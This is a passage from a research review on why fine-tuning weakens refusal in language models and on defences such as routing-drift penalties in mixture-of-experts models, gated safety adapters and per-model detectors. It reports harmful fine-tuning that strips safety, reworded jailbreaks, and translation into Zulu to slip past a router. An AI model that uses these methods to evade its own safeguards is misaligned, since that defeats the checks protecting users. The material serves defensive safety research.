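| Llama, 256 examples | 0% | 85.7% / 74.8% | 24.5% / 58.8% | 77.6% / 67.3% |
| Llama, 10,000 examples | 0% | 59.6% / 67.6% | 11.0% / 31.2% | 42.1% / 49.4% |
| Qwen, none | 7.3% | 63.6% / 57.9% | 4.5% / 9.1% | 32.7% / 60.3% |
| Qwen, 256 examples | 0% | 72.4% / 69.4% | 0.1% / 21.2% | 18.7% / 52.1% |
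| Qwen, 10,000 examples | 0% | 67.5% / 57.6% | 2.5% / 16.7% | 24.5% / 34.2% |

A hundred examples amount to only 25 updates with five passes in batches of 20. Llama with 256 extra safety examples had a perfect score of 0% before fine-tuning, but still ended up worse than the released model. Results were similar with Dolly in place of Alpaca, and with a Llama model whose extra safety training used direct preference optimisation.

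Full fine-tuning damaged general ability as well as refusal. The released Llama model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, when guessing gives 25%. Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild, which understates it for full fine-tuning. LoRA gives clearer evidence that refusal can weaken without a large loss of general ability. After 5,000 examples, the model still scored 65.3% on MMLU but answered 44.8% of harmful requests harmfully. LoRA training on 5,000 examples also took about 40 times as many updates as training on 100, so the difference between the two results is consistent with damage building up slowly, though two points are too few to show the shape of the curve.

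### Low-conflict examples also do damage

A common explanation for the damage is gradient conflict. On this view, a minority of harmless examples have gradients similar to those of harmful ones, and training on that minority weakens refusal. If so, removing those examples should protect the model.

Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched a gradient computed from harmful data, then trained on the 100 that matched least and so conflicted least with safety training. The released Llama model's attack success rate was 52.7% after this training, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples. For the two versions with extra safety training, the rates were 54.2% and 54.6% with low-conflict examples, compared with 83.0% and 63.4% with random ones. A second selection method gave rates between 61.8% and 70.6%, in one case higher than the rate for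 random selection. Conflict therefore makes the damage worse, but refusal collapses even when there is little conflict.

This fits Springer and colleagues' theory fairly well. A ranking made before training measures conflict only at the starting weights, but the gradients can change direction during training. This change may also explain why A-GEM, which checks for conflict at every update, worked so well on harmless data.

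### A refusal signal that loses at the output

To look for the damage, Guo and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix for each part of the network on 100 harmful requests paired with refusals, and compared the matrix's largest eigenvalue before and after training. As a control, they did the same with science questions and correct answers. In the released Llama model, the sharpest direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusal and 27% for science, so the results of both papers indicate that refusal depends on relatively few directions.

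Springer and colleagues place alignment in directions that are already sharp before fine-tuning. However, Guo and colleagues found that extra safety training made refusal about a hundred times less sharp in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the middle layers became flatter still, but sharpness in the last layer's feedforward output weights rose by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 for science questions. If these results are typical, the starting sharpness in Springer and colleagues' bound would be small. The bound would then be too weak to explain a collapse within 25 updates, and most of the vulnerability would have to develop during fine-tuning.

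However, part of this pattern may come from how Guo and colleagues measured sharpness. They used gradients of fixed refusals, which are small when the model already assigns the refusal a high probability. For a single token, the error signal is roughly one minus the token's probability, and the sharpness depends on the square of that signal. Raising the probability from 50% to 99% lowers the square from 0.25 to 0.0001, and lowering the probability again restores the sharpness. The sharpening could therefore be a consequence of lost refusal as well as a cause.

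In a more direct test of cause, the safety-trained model's residual stream was copied into the fine-tuned model, one layer at a time, at the position where the answer begins. The outcome measure was the refusal margin, which is the highest score for a refusal word minus the highest score for a compliance word. Patching deeper layers restored more of the margin, and patching the final layer restored 96.9% of its original value. Copying in the other direction made the safety-trained model favour compliance.

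That figure is less informative than it looks. Only a normalisation step and the output weights come after the final layer, so a patch there supplies almost the finished answer, including whatever the earlier layers contributed. The weaker effect of patching earlier layers is better evidence, because it means the fine-tuned later layers can still turn a good intermediate state into compliance. Lee and colleagues restored refusal by patching the middle of Llama, but they did so at every token of the prompt and the answer. Guo and colleagues patched a single position, so the later layers could still read the altered states at every other position.

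Cao and colleagues found the change at the end of the prompt. They applied the original model's harmfulness classifier to the last token of the request and the last token of the chat template, where the model computes the first word of its answer. At the last request token, the fine-tuned models kept 97% to 113% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests. At the last template token, models with weakened refusal kept a median of 38%, and the others kept 87%. The representations of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless ones, and they had moved furthest for the requests that the model went on to answer.

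Some of this is a general effect of training on answers. A classifier for the length of the request also lost accuracy at the end of the template, but the drop was smaller and tracked refusal less closely. A new classifier fitted to each fine-tuned model recovered part of the separation, so fine-tuning had partly rearranged the information. The study is correlational, but it suggests that the refusal signal weakens just before the answer, as well as being outweighed by a stronger push to comply.

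### Early, middle or output layers

The two accounts lead to different expectations about where a provider should block updates.

Under the drift account, protecting only the early layers would preserve refusal partially at best, because the sensitive directions are spread over every layer and training could still reach those in later layers. The routing account places the failure near the output, so it gives little reason to start with the early layers. Yet *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports that the bottom layers play a crucial role in forgetting an earlier task, and that freezing the bottom three or six substantially reduces the forgetting. Freezing the lower half of Llama also protected refusal against fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples.

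The middle layers matter more than Guo and colleagues imply. In Cao and colleagues' eight models, the difference between weakened and intact refusal appeared between 30% and 69% of the way through the network, and in five of them it appeared by the halfway point. A gate in the middle layers might preserve the refusal signal as it forms, but later layers could still outweigh it.

The routing account supports protecting the output layers, and Guo and colleagues call for methods that do this directly. But if earlier layers learn a strong push towards answering, frozen output layers will pass it on. When Lee and colleagues froze the output end of Llama instead of the lower layers, five harmful examples were enough to remove most of its refusals. Harmless data might have a different effect. Repeating Guo and colleagues' Alpaca runs with only the last few layers frozen would test this with little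 compute.

### Whether this is forgetting

A small amount of safety data restores refusal. After Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 100 Alpaca examples, 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples. General ability mostly held steady during the repair, although reading comprehension fell by 11 and 13 points in the two fully fine-tuned models with the most safety training.

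Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, restored refusal with a single training example, a request to bypass security checks paired with a short refusal. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful examples, which raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 95.5%. Ten passes over the one refusal lowered the rate to 0%. Mistral-7B's rate rose from 23.6% to 98.5% and then fell to 16.4%. Models fine-tuned on harmless tasks also recovered, with almost no loss of accuracy on those tasks. The gradient from one general refusal pointed in much the same directions as the average gradient from 256 such refusals, which may be why one was enough.

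Some refusal can be recovered without further training. Guo and colleagues made the fine-tuned Llama models begin every answer with an apology such as "I'm sorry". The attack success rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. Any language model tends to continue an apology with a refusal, which probably explains part of the drop. But that tendency can't explain why the prefix worked so much better after more safety training, so something from that training must have survived.

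Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, also conclude that fine-tuning displaces safety behaviour without erasing it. In all six models, prediction errors on harmful texts before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.77 or higher, far above that for ordinary instructions. This is weak evidence that the refusal behaviour survived, because a model can stop refusing even if the same harmful texts remain hard for it to predict.

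Fast relearning isn't conclusive either, because refusal is easy to learn. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, trained a model to give one fixed refusal to every harmful request. It learned this in about 100 steps, and learned an unrelated fixed sentence just as fast. They argue that stock refusals are an isolated habit with little connection to the rest of what a model can say, so later training easily displaces them. They then replaced the stock refusals with answers that explain why each request is harmful. After further fine-tuning, 70.1% of Mistral-7B's answers were harmful, compared with 86.5% for the stock refusals. But the model trained on explanations had also started out safer, and the rate rose by about 60 points in both cases, so the explanations didn't make refusal much more durable.

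Guo and colleagues gave the ten repair examples only to models that had already had safety training, and not to a base model without it as a control. If the same examples taught a base model to refuse equally well, fast recovery would not show whether fine-tuning had preserved any of the original safety training. If the base model needed many more examples, the difference would measure how much of that training remained.

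"Forgetting" accurately describes the change in behaviour, since the model used to refuse and, after learning something else, no longer does. But the word can misleadingly suggest that the model no longer recognises harmful requests, or that restoring refusal requires repeating the original safety training. Masse and colleagues' network had to keep a hundred tasks without revisiting any of them, whereas a provider can repair refusal in minutes after a customer's training has finished, so a gate has to improve on that repair. The repair may not restore the original behaviour exactly. In several of these experiments the repaired model refused more harmful requests than the original had, and neither Guo and colleagues' tests nor the main results of *Safety at One Shot* include over-refusal.

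## Mixture-of-experts models, which already route each input

Repairing refusal after fine-tuning takes few resources, but a model whose structure protected refusal would not need the repair. Many current language models already contain a form of sparse gating that might protect it. In a mixture-of-experts model, each feedforward block contains several separate networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss, Meta's Llama 4, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek V4 among the models with this design. The design is meant to make models more efficient. OLMoE, a small open model, has 6.9 billion parameters but uses only 1.3 billion per token.

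### How a router picks experts

The router takes the residual stream $h$ at a token and computes a score $r_i=w_i\cdot h$ for each expert, where $w_i$ is a trainable vector. It turns the scores into weights, selects the set $T$ of the $k$ highest, and adds up the outputs of those experts:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}},\qquad y=\sum_{i\in T}p_i\,E_i(h).$$

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and $k$ is 2. The weights are 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%, so the output is $0.64\,E_1(h)+0.24\,E_2(h)$. Some models rescale the selected weights to add up to 1. Experts 3 and 4 do not run, so this token contributes nothing to the gradient of their parameters, just as in XdG. OLMoE runs 8 of 64 experts in each layer, and Qwen3-30B runs 8 of 128. Memory layers apply the same sparse selection to a million tiny slots instead of dozens of large experts.

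The resemblance to XdG is only partial:

| | XdG | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the gate | Random choice, then fixed | Learned together with the experts |
| When it chooses | Once per task | For every token, in every routed layer |
| What the choice depends on | A task label | The residual stream |
| Can fine-tuning change the choice? | No | Yes |

Because the router selects experts separately for each token, even a short text uses much of the model. Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, counted the router's selections in Mixtral 8x7B, which runs two of eight experts in each of its 32 layers. For an average harmless prompt, 151 of the 256 experts were needed to account for 80% of the selections, and 210 to account for 95%.

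Developers also encourage even use of the experts during training, because otherwise the router tends to send most tokens to a few of them. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that this can push the router to spread tokens about the same subject over many experts. Fine-tuning on a few thousand maths problems would therefore probably train most of the experts, including any that refusal depends on. Unlike XdG, an ordinary router doesn't limit how much of the model one task can train.

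### Fine-tuning changes the routes

Suppose expert 2 in the example makes refusal more likely, and fine-tuning lowers its score on a harmful request from 2 to 0.5. Expert 3 then replaces it, and expert 2 no longer contributes to refusal even though its weights have not changed.

Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, call this kind of change safety routing drift. They measure it at the last token of a harmful request $x$, by comparing the routing weights before and after fine-tuning:

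$$d(x)=\sum_i p_i^{\text{original}}(x)\,\log\frac{p_i^{\text{original}}(x)}{p_i^{\text{tuned}}(x)} .$$

The drift is zero if the routing weights stay the same, and it is about 0.15 in the example. It measures changes in all the routing weights, so it can rise even when the same experts run.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 5,500 harmless Alpaca examples, and separately on 5,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 500 harmful examples. In both cases, routing drift and the share of harmful answers rose together, and both rose much further with the harmful examples. This correlation is weak evidence that drift causes harmful answers, because any two quantities that grow during training will correlate. In a more direct test, reported in the conference slides *SafeMoE*, Kim, Song and colleagues restored a fine-tuned model's original routing weights, and it produced fewer harmful answers.

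In this set-up, the LoRA adapters changed only the attention layers, so all the routers and experts kept their original weights. OLMoE's share of harmful answers still rose from 0% to 62% after training on the mixed data. The routes drifted because the altered attention layers changed the residual stream that the routers take as input. *GRIP* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from models, also points out that routers with frozen weights can still change their decisions.

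Changes to the routers' own weights can also cause forgetting. *SAME* (2026) describes a model that learned a series of tasks with images and text. Replacing its routers with ones from later in training lowered performance on the first task, even though the experts and internal representations were kept fixed. A provider therefore has to protect routing decisions from changes in both the router and its input.

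### Holding the routes in place

SafeMoE, the defence that Kim and colleagues built, does this by adding a penalty on drift:

$$L_{\text{route}}=\mathbb{E}_{x,\ell}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\operatorname{softmax}\frac{r_\ell^{\text{original}}(x)}{\tau}\;\middle\|\;\operatorname{softmax}\frac{r_\ell(x)}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the same measure of difference as before, and the average runs over harmful requests $x$ and layers $\ell$. A temperature $\tau$ below 1 concentrates the penalty on the highest-scoring experts. Before fine-tuning, the provider records the original routing weights on 100 harmful requests. It then trains on the customer's data as usual and, once per pass through the data, runs some extra steps to reduce the penalty. Unlike replay, this method needs no refusals or other safe answers.

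Kim and colleagues tested SafeMoE on dialogue summaries and SQL database queries, adding 500 harmful examples to 5,000 ordinary ones. They compared it with SafeInstr, a form of replay. Each cell shows the share of harmful answers, then the score on the customer's task.

| Model and task | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | SafeInstr | SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, summaries | 0% / 31.8 | 62% / 49.3 | 46% / 49.5 | 5% / 48.9 |
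| OLMoE, SQL | 0% / 43.0 | 64% / 58.5 | 41% / 58.9 | 17% / 59.0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, summaries | 3% / 36.6 | 49% / 50.4 | 11% / 50.6 | 0% / 50.6 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, SQL | 3% / 38.4 | 37% / 70.2 | 8% / 69.3 | 1% / 69.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, summaries | 0% / 34.0 | 70% / 52.0 | 25% / 52.1 | 1% / 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, SQL | 0% / 29.6 | 72% / 70.1 | 21% / 70.2 | 4% / 69.1 |

Task scores fell by at most one point, partly because Kim and colleagues chose the temperature to keep the drop that small. Training OLMoE took about 2% longer. SafeMoE also worked with full fine-tuning, where 2% of answers were harmful, compared with 58% without it.

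The method also worked on five larger models with 21 to 141 billion parameters, including gpt-oss-20b and Llama 4 Scout. After training on 500 examples, all harmful, the models gave harmful answers 67% to 84% of the time without the method and 2% to 8% with it. Freezing the lower layers of dense models had failed after 100 such examples, although the models and training recipe were different.

Why SafeMoE works is less clear. The router's scores are linear functions of the residual stream. In the LoRA runs, where the routers could not change, training could restore the scores only by moving the stream back towards its original state. This happened near the end of the prompt, close to where Cao and colleagues found that the refusal signal weakens. So part of the benefit may come from restoring activations that all later computation uses, whichever experts run. The slides' test with restored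 routing suggests that the choice of experts matters too. A comparison with an equally strong penalty on the activations would help separate the two effects.

Kim and colleagues did not report over-refusal. SafeMoE often gave the experts most associated with harmful requests more weight than they had originally, so the models may have become more cautious in general.

### Safety training can take a detour

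A router can also make safety training look more effective than it is. During safety training, a model can lower its error by sending harmful requests to experts that already produce refusals, without changing the experts that produce harmful answers. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, using harmful requests that people had reworded to get past refusals. After full-parameter safety training, OLMoE gave harmless answers to 99% to 100% of these requests. When the researchers forced the trained model to process the prompt using the routes it had used before safety training, this fell to between 54% and 61%.

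Their alternative, routing-aware safety alignment (RASA), trains the experts and the routers in turn:

1. Pair each plain harmful request that the model refuses with a reworded version that it answers.
2. Find the experts that run more often on the reworded versions, and select the top 10% to 15% in each layer.
3. Freeze the routers and everything else, and train only the selected experts to refuse the reworded requests.
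4. Freeze all the experts, and train the routers to send a reworded request along much the same route as the plain one.

Three rounds of this raised the share of harmless answers in OLMoE from 47% to 100%, from 10% to 100% and from 24% to 98% on three kinds of rewording. In Qwen3-30B, the three shares started between 4% and 9% and all reached 100%. General knowledge and maths scores mostly held steady. Over-refusal rose from 17% to 24% in OLMoE and from 5% to 24% in Qwen3, although Liang and colleagues describe it as controlled. Full-parameter safety training led to over-refusal of at least 50%.

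With its original routes restored, the RASA model still gave harmless answers to 94% to 96% of the requests. This comparison favours RASA by design, because RASA's training changes the routes only slightly, so restoring them has little effect. Resetting the weights of the repaired experts gives better evidence. It lowered the share of harmless answers from 100% to 31%, while resetting equally many random experts lowered it only to 92%. Training the routers alone left OLMoE no safer than the original on at least two of the three kinds of rewording, so consistent routing can preserve good behaviour only if the experts already have it.

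The two papers define "safety-critical experts" differently. Kim and colleagues use the term for the experts that process harmful requests in a model that refuses them, while Liang and colleagues use it for the experts that run unusually often when a refusal fails. This may be why Kim and colleagues found the most drift in OLMoE's upper layers, while 86% to 96% of the experts that RASA selected were in the lowest four of the model's 16 layers. A provider that wanted to freeze or protect "the safety experts" would have to choose between these definitions.

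Liang and colleagues did not fine-tune the repaired models on a customer's task, so nobody knows whether the repair would last. Meng and colleagues ran a similar test on SEAL, a method that puts safety training where the router cannot bypass it. Many recent models have shared experts, which run on every token alongside those the router selects. SEAL trains small adapters on only these experts. In DeepSeekMoE-16B, it lowered the attack success rate on plain harmful requests from 61.3% to 8.5%. But after further fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples, the rate rose to 86.5%, compared with 94.1% without SEAL. The other three models also kept some of the benefit, most clearly GLM-4.7-Flash, where the rate was 48.9% with SEAL and 77.8% without it.

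Shared experts run on every token, but they can still be outweighed, like the maths tutor's always-on safety units. Here, the later fine-tuning could also overwrite them. *MESA* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead spreads safety training over more of the routed experts and trains the router to activate them.

### Sorting by topic

Gating can protect refusal only if a customer's fine-tuning data and harmful requests use different experts. But routers choose experts mainly by topic, and harmful and harmless requests on the same topic take similar routes, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *RASET*. In a much smaller comparison of ten harmless and ten harmful prompts, Siddiky also found that Mixtral used mostly the same experts for both.

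*The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) cites evidence that routes only weakly match human subject categories such as chemistry or law, so "topic" here does not mean a subject in that sense. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that experts in early layers join word fragments, those in middle layers handle syntax, and those in deeper layers retrieve knowledge about particular fields.

Lasy and colleagues found that a single expert usually serves many unrelated purposes. For each expert, they took the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would select it, and grouped them by meaning. If an expert were devoted to one subject, all 20 features would fall into one group, while 20 random features would fall into about 17. Experts averaged 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. Even an expert that seldom runs on maths might therefore contribute to several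 unrelated skills, and training it for one could disturb the others.

Sorting by topic could still give the maths tutor some accidental protection. Quadratic equations and pipe bombs share little vocabulary or subject matter, so the pupil's dangerous question would partly use experts that the tutor's training had changed less. A chemistry tutor would get much less protection, because a harmless question about why some mixtures burn quickly would take a similar route to a request for a bomb recipe. The customer's data would therefore train many of the same experts needed to refuse the dangerous request. Keeping the routes fixed during fine-tuning would not separate them, because they already overlapped before it.

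A router could in principle route requests by risk. Its scores are linear functions of the residual stream, as are the probes that separate harmful requests from harmless ones. But training doesn't require separate experts for dangerous requests. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction and balanced use of the experts, and safety training rewards refusals regardless of which parts of the model produce them.

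## Turning safety on when a request looks risky

Several groups have trained a gate to sort requests by risk. They keep safety in a small separate module, which the gate switches on when a request looks dangerous. This reverses XdG, because the customer's task can use the whole model and safety has the separate part. Like the third design for the maths tutor, these systems depend on the accuracy of their detectors.

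### A safety adapter of variable strength

*CLEAR* (2026) takes a chat model, freezes its weights, and adds a safety adapter and a gate. The adapter is a LoRA update $\Delta W$ to some of the attention weights. The gate is a small network whose input is the model's hidden states on the user's prompt, averaged over three middle and late layers. Its output is a single number $g$ between 0 and 1, and each adapted layer then computes

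$$h' = Wh+g\,\Delta W h .$$

Suppose a layer's original output is $Wh=(4,\,1)$, where a larger first number makes answering more likely and a larger second number makes refusing more likely, and the adapter's contribution is $\Delta Wh=(-2,\,6)$. If the gate gives a question about quadratic equations a score of $g=0.05$, the output becomes (3.9, 1.3), close to the original. If it gives the pipe-bomb question $g=0.95$, the output becomes (2.1, 6.7). A real layer's output has thousands of numbers without such clear meanings, but the arithmetic is the same. The model computes $g$ once, with the adapter off, and uses that value in every adapted layer for the whole answer.

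The gate and the adapter train together on about 262,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a dataset that is roughly half harmful. Some of its harmful prompts hide their purpose, and some of its harmless ones look dangerous. The training error has three parts:

$$L=\lambda_1L_{\text{label}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{pair}}+L_{\text{answer}} .$$

- $L_{\text{label}}$ penalises wrong scores. A harmful prompt costs $-\log g$ and a harmless one costs $-\log(1-g)$, so a harmful prompt costs about 0.05 when $g$ is 0.95 and 3.0 when $g$ is 0.05. The disguised and dangerous-looking prompts get extra weight.
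- $L_{\text{pair}}$ compares harmful prompts $u$ with harmless prompts $s$ in the same batch, and each pair costs $\max(0,\,m-(g_u-g_s))$. With a margin $m$ of 0.7, a harmful prompt at 0.8 and a harmless one at 0.3 cost 0.2, because they are only 0.5 apart. The most confused pairs count most.
- $L_{\text{answer}}$ is the usual prediction error on safe answers to the harmful prompts, plus a penalty on the size of the adapter.

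The adapter is never trained on harmless prompts, so only a low gate score keeps it from affecting them. The table compares CLEAR with two kinds of safety training that use the same data but apply to every request.

| Model and method | HarmBench attack success | Over-refusal (XSTest) | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 32.3% | 2.8% | 75.1% | 66.8% |
| Full safety fine-tuning | 2.0% | 10.8% | 66.3% | 63.9% |
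| Adapter always on | 0.0% | 6.4% | 66.7% | 64.2% |
| CLEAR | 0.5% | 4.8% | 73.5% | 63.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, original | 9.5% | 4.8% | 46.5% | 56.7% |
| Full safety fine-tuning | 0.0% | 5.2% | 38.1% | 55.5% |
| Adapter always on | 1.0% | 4.4% | 38.2% | 54.5% |
| CLEAR | 0.0% | 9.6% | 41.6% | 55.4% |

On Llama, CLEAR was almost as safe as the always-on adapter and lost less than two points of maths accuracy, compared with eight for the always-on adapter. But Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about three points, slightly more than with the always-on adapter, although a closed gate should have changed almost nothing. The gate probably opened partway on some questions, since MMLU covers subjects such as medicine, law and computer security. On Gemma, CLEAR doubled over-refusal.

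The gate also separates harmful from harmless prompts less sharply than the example scores of 0.05 and 0.95 suggest. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was only 0.24 higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, and in the 0.5-billion-parameter version the gap was 0.09. Attack success still fell to 2% or less in both models. Because training scales the adapter by the actual score, the adapter can learn to produce refusals at moderate strength, but then it is probably active on many harmless prompts too.

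All these experiments started from safety-trained models, and none included fine-tuning on a customer's task. CLEAR shows that a model can keep extra safety training in a conditional adapter with less loss of maths ability, but not whether the adapter would still work after a customer's fine-tuning. That training would change the hidden states that the gate depends on. The adapter would also have almost no effect on harmful requests with low scores, and the customer's model might refuse these less often than the original Llama did.

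### Repairing refusal after the customer has finished

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, add the safety module after a customer has fine-tuned the model on data that may contain harmful examples. The provider wants to restore refusals without disturbing the new skill.

They first use the original model to choose two layers. Much as in the search for SPPFT's safety layers, they strengthen or weaken each layer's weights, here by 10% or 20%, and count how many harmless requests containing alarming words the model refuses. A layer's score is the number of refusals with stronger weights minus the number with weaker weights, divided by the size of the change. In Llama-3.1-8B, layer 13 had the highest score, +200, which corresponds to 20 extra refusals for a 10% change. Layer 12 had the lowest, −185.

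After the customer's fine-tuning, the provider trains a recovery adapter on just these two layers, using 100 harmful requests paired with safe answers. A router then chooses between the customer's model with and without the adapter. It takes the hidden state $r(x)$ at the last token of a prompt $x$ and compares it with stored hidden states for $N$ harmful and $N$ harmless reference prompts:

$$S(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[\cos\bigl(r(x),\,r(x_i^{\text{harmful}})\bigr)-\cos\bigl(r(x),\,r(x_i^{\text{harmless}})\bigr)\Bigr].$$

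If the average similarity is 0.62 to the harmful references and 0.55 to the harmless ones, $S$ is 0.07. This is above the threshold of zero, so the adapter switches on.

In the main test, Llama-3.1-8B learned to classify film reviews (SST2) from 1,000 examples, of which 0% to 20% were harmful. Compared with no defence, SLDR reduced the average share of answers to harmful requests that Llama Guard 3 labelled unsafe from 11.54% to 0.08%, while accuracy on the reviews went from 92.4% to 92.3%. On Mistral-7B, with a tenth of the data harmful, the unsafe share fell from 49.4% to 0.1%. After full fine-tuning of Llama, 1.1% of answers were unsafe with SLDR, compared with 51.1% with the single-example repair from *Safety at One Shot*.

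The choice of layers had little effect on these results. On Mistral, an adapter trained on other layers left 0.2% of answers unsafe, compared with 0.1% for the two selected layers. On Qwen2.5 the figures were 0.9% and 0.2%, but only 3.2% of the undefended model's answers were unsafe. The router mattered much more because it preserved accuracy on the customer's task. On news classification, accuracy was 84.3% with the router and 72.7% with the adapter always on.

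At a threshold of zero, the router made no mistakes on a mix of plainly harmful requests and harmless prompts, and the model refused none of the harmless ones. But the harmless prompts were all news items from AG News, which look nothing like harmful requests. A harder test would use harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as the safe prompts in XSTest. Small increases in the threshold also let harmful requests through, about 5% of them at 0.04 and 41% at 0.10.

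SLDR was weaker against disguised requests. When the researchers translated harmful requests into Zulu, 61.5% of the answers were unsafe with SLDR, compared with 66.8% without a defence. For jailbreak prompts that people had written and shared online, the rates were 15.5% with SLDR, 18.2% without a defence, and 12.9% for the original model before any fine-tuning. It isn't clear how often the router missed these requests and how often the adapter switched on but failed to produce a refusal. Zhang and colleagues didn't test requests deliberately worded to score below the threshold, and they list this among the method's limitations.

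### A detector made for each fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning can shift a model's activations enough to make a fixed detector unreliable, as happened with the probe whose threshold no longer fit. SLDR partly avoids this by computing its reference states in the repaired model. If fine-tuning shifts all activations in roughly the same way, the reference states shift along with the activations for new prompts.

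*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) makes a new detector for every fine-tuned model. It runs 50 prompts from the customer's field through the model and averages the hidden states at each layer. A second network, called a hypernetwork, takes these averages and outputs all the weights of the detector, a small side network that scores each incoming prompt using the fine-tuned model's activations. Prompts that score above 0.5 get a refusal, and the rest go to the fine-tuned model unchanged. Making the detector takes one pass through the hypernetwork and needs no safety examples, although training the hypernetwork beforehand does need them.

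They trained the hypernetwork on models fine-tuned on 18 datasets and tested it on models fine-tuned on four others, using three different sets of four. Across the 12 held-out versions of Llama-3-8B, the average share of harmful answers on BeaverTails fell from 22.4% to 0.1%, and average task accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.5%. Most of the lost accuracy came from AG News and Dolly, where accuracy fell by about 3.5 points each. They did not measure how often the models refused harmless prompts that look dangerous.

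A side network made for a LoRA-trained model also worked, without changes, on a model fully fine-tuned on the same data. This is convenient for a provider and suggests that a good detector may not need to match each model closely.

These experiments also provide the best evidence for leaving the customer's weights unchanged. When Aliev and colleagues applied the repair from *Safety at One Shot* to the same 12 Llama models, average task accuracy fell from 69.3% to 54.0%, and accuracy on science questions fell from 86.6% to 18.8%. *Safety at One Shot* had reported almost no loss, so the size of the loss may depend heavily on the training settings. A conditional system avoids this risk for every request that the detector classifies as harmless.

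### How this differs from an external filter

A provider could instead put an ordinary safety classifier in front of the model and block whatever it flags. HyperSafe is close to this, since its side network only chooses between a refusal and the customer's model. It differs mainly in classifying prompts from the model's activations rather than from the text alone.

Aliev and colleagues compare HyperSafe with Llama Guard 4, a separate 12-billion-parameter classifier. They report failure rates of 6.5% on AdvBench, 6.7% on HEx-PHI and 53.6% on BeaverTails for Llama Guard, and 0.1% or less for HyperSafe. The two systems' rates can't measure the same thing. Without a filter, the fine-tuned models gave harmful answers to 22.4% of the BeaverTails prompts on average, and blocking some requests cannot raise that rate to 53.6%. The Llama Guard figure must be the share of prompts it failed to flag,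 many of which the model would have declined anyway. HyperSafe had also trained on other BeaverTails examples. A fair comparison would put both detectors in front of the same models and count harmful answers.

*CLEAR* compares its gate with two external classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and PromptGuard, on XSTest. The gate had a better trade-off between missed harmful prompts and false alarms than either classifier. Its version for Gemma has about 660,000 parameters, compared with eight billion for Llama Guard 3. PromptGuard flagged nearly every prompt in the test, including harmless ones, but its developers built it to catch attempts to manipulate a model's instructions rather than harmful requests in general.

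The effect of a false alarm may be a more important difference between a filter and an adapter. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its detector flags 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. It flags 95 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones. A filter that blocks everything it flags would refuse all 999, whereas an adapter only makes refusal more likely. When Zhang and colleagues set their threshold so low that every news item went through the recovery adapter, the model refused 14.5% of them. At that rate, it would wrongly refuse about 145 of the 999 harmless requests. Some of the other answers would be worse than usual, since the always-on adapter reduced accuracy on news topics. Harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones would probably fare worse than news items.

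A risky request that either system misses reaches the customer's model with little or no protection. An external classifier has one clear advantage, which is that the customer cannot alter it through training.

It is also unclear how much the recovery adapter contributes to SLDR's success. In the main test the customer's training was a LoRA adapter, so the provider could have left it out for flagged requests, as with the maths tutor. The original model gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of the BeaverTails prompts, while SLDR's rate was zero when a tenth of the customer's data was harmful. The recovery adapter therefore improved on the simpler approach by at most 1.5 percentage points there, and the rest of the safety improvement came from the router. The recovery adapter would be more useful after full fine-tuning, when going back to the original weights means keeping a second copy of the model.

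### Context supplied by the prompt

A provider can also supply the context by adding an instruction to the prompt. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024), Lyu, Zhao and colleagues tested what happens when a model has a safety prompt during fine-tuning, during use, or both. They used the prompt Meta recommended for Llama 2, an instruction to be helpful while staying safe. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K and tested it on DirectHarm4, a set of 400 harmful requests from categories in which fine-tuned models fail most often. They also wrote GSM-Danger, a set of 100 prompts that begin like a school maths problem and end with a harmful request.

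| Safety prompt in training | Safety prompt in use | DirectHarm4 attack success | GSM-Danger attack success | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 11.0% | 22% | 33.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 18.1% | 38% | 33.5% |
| No | Yes | 1.1% | 5% | 30.0% |

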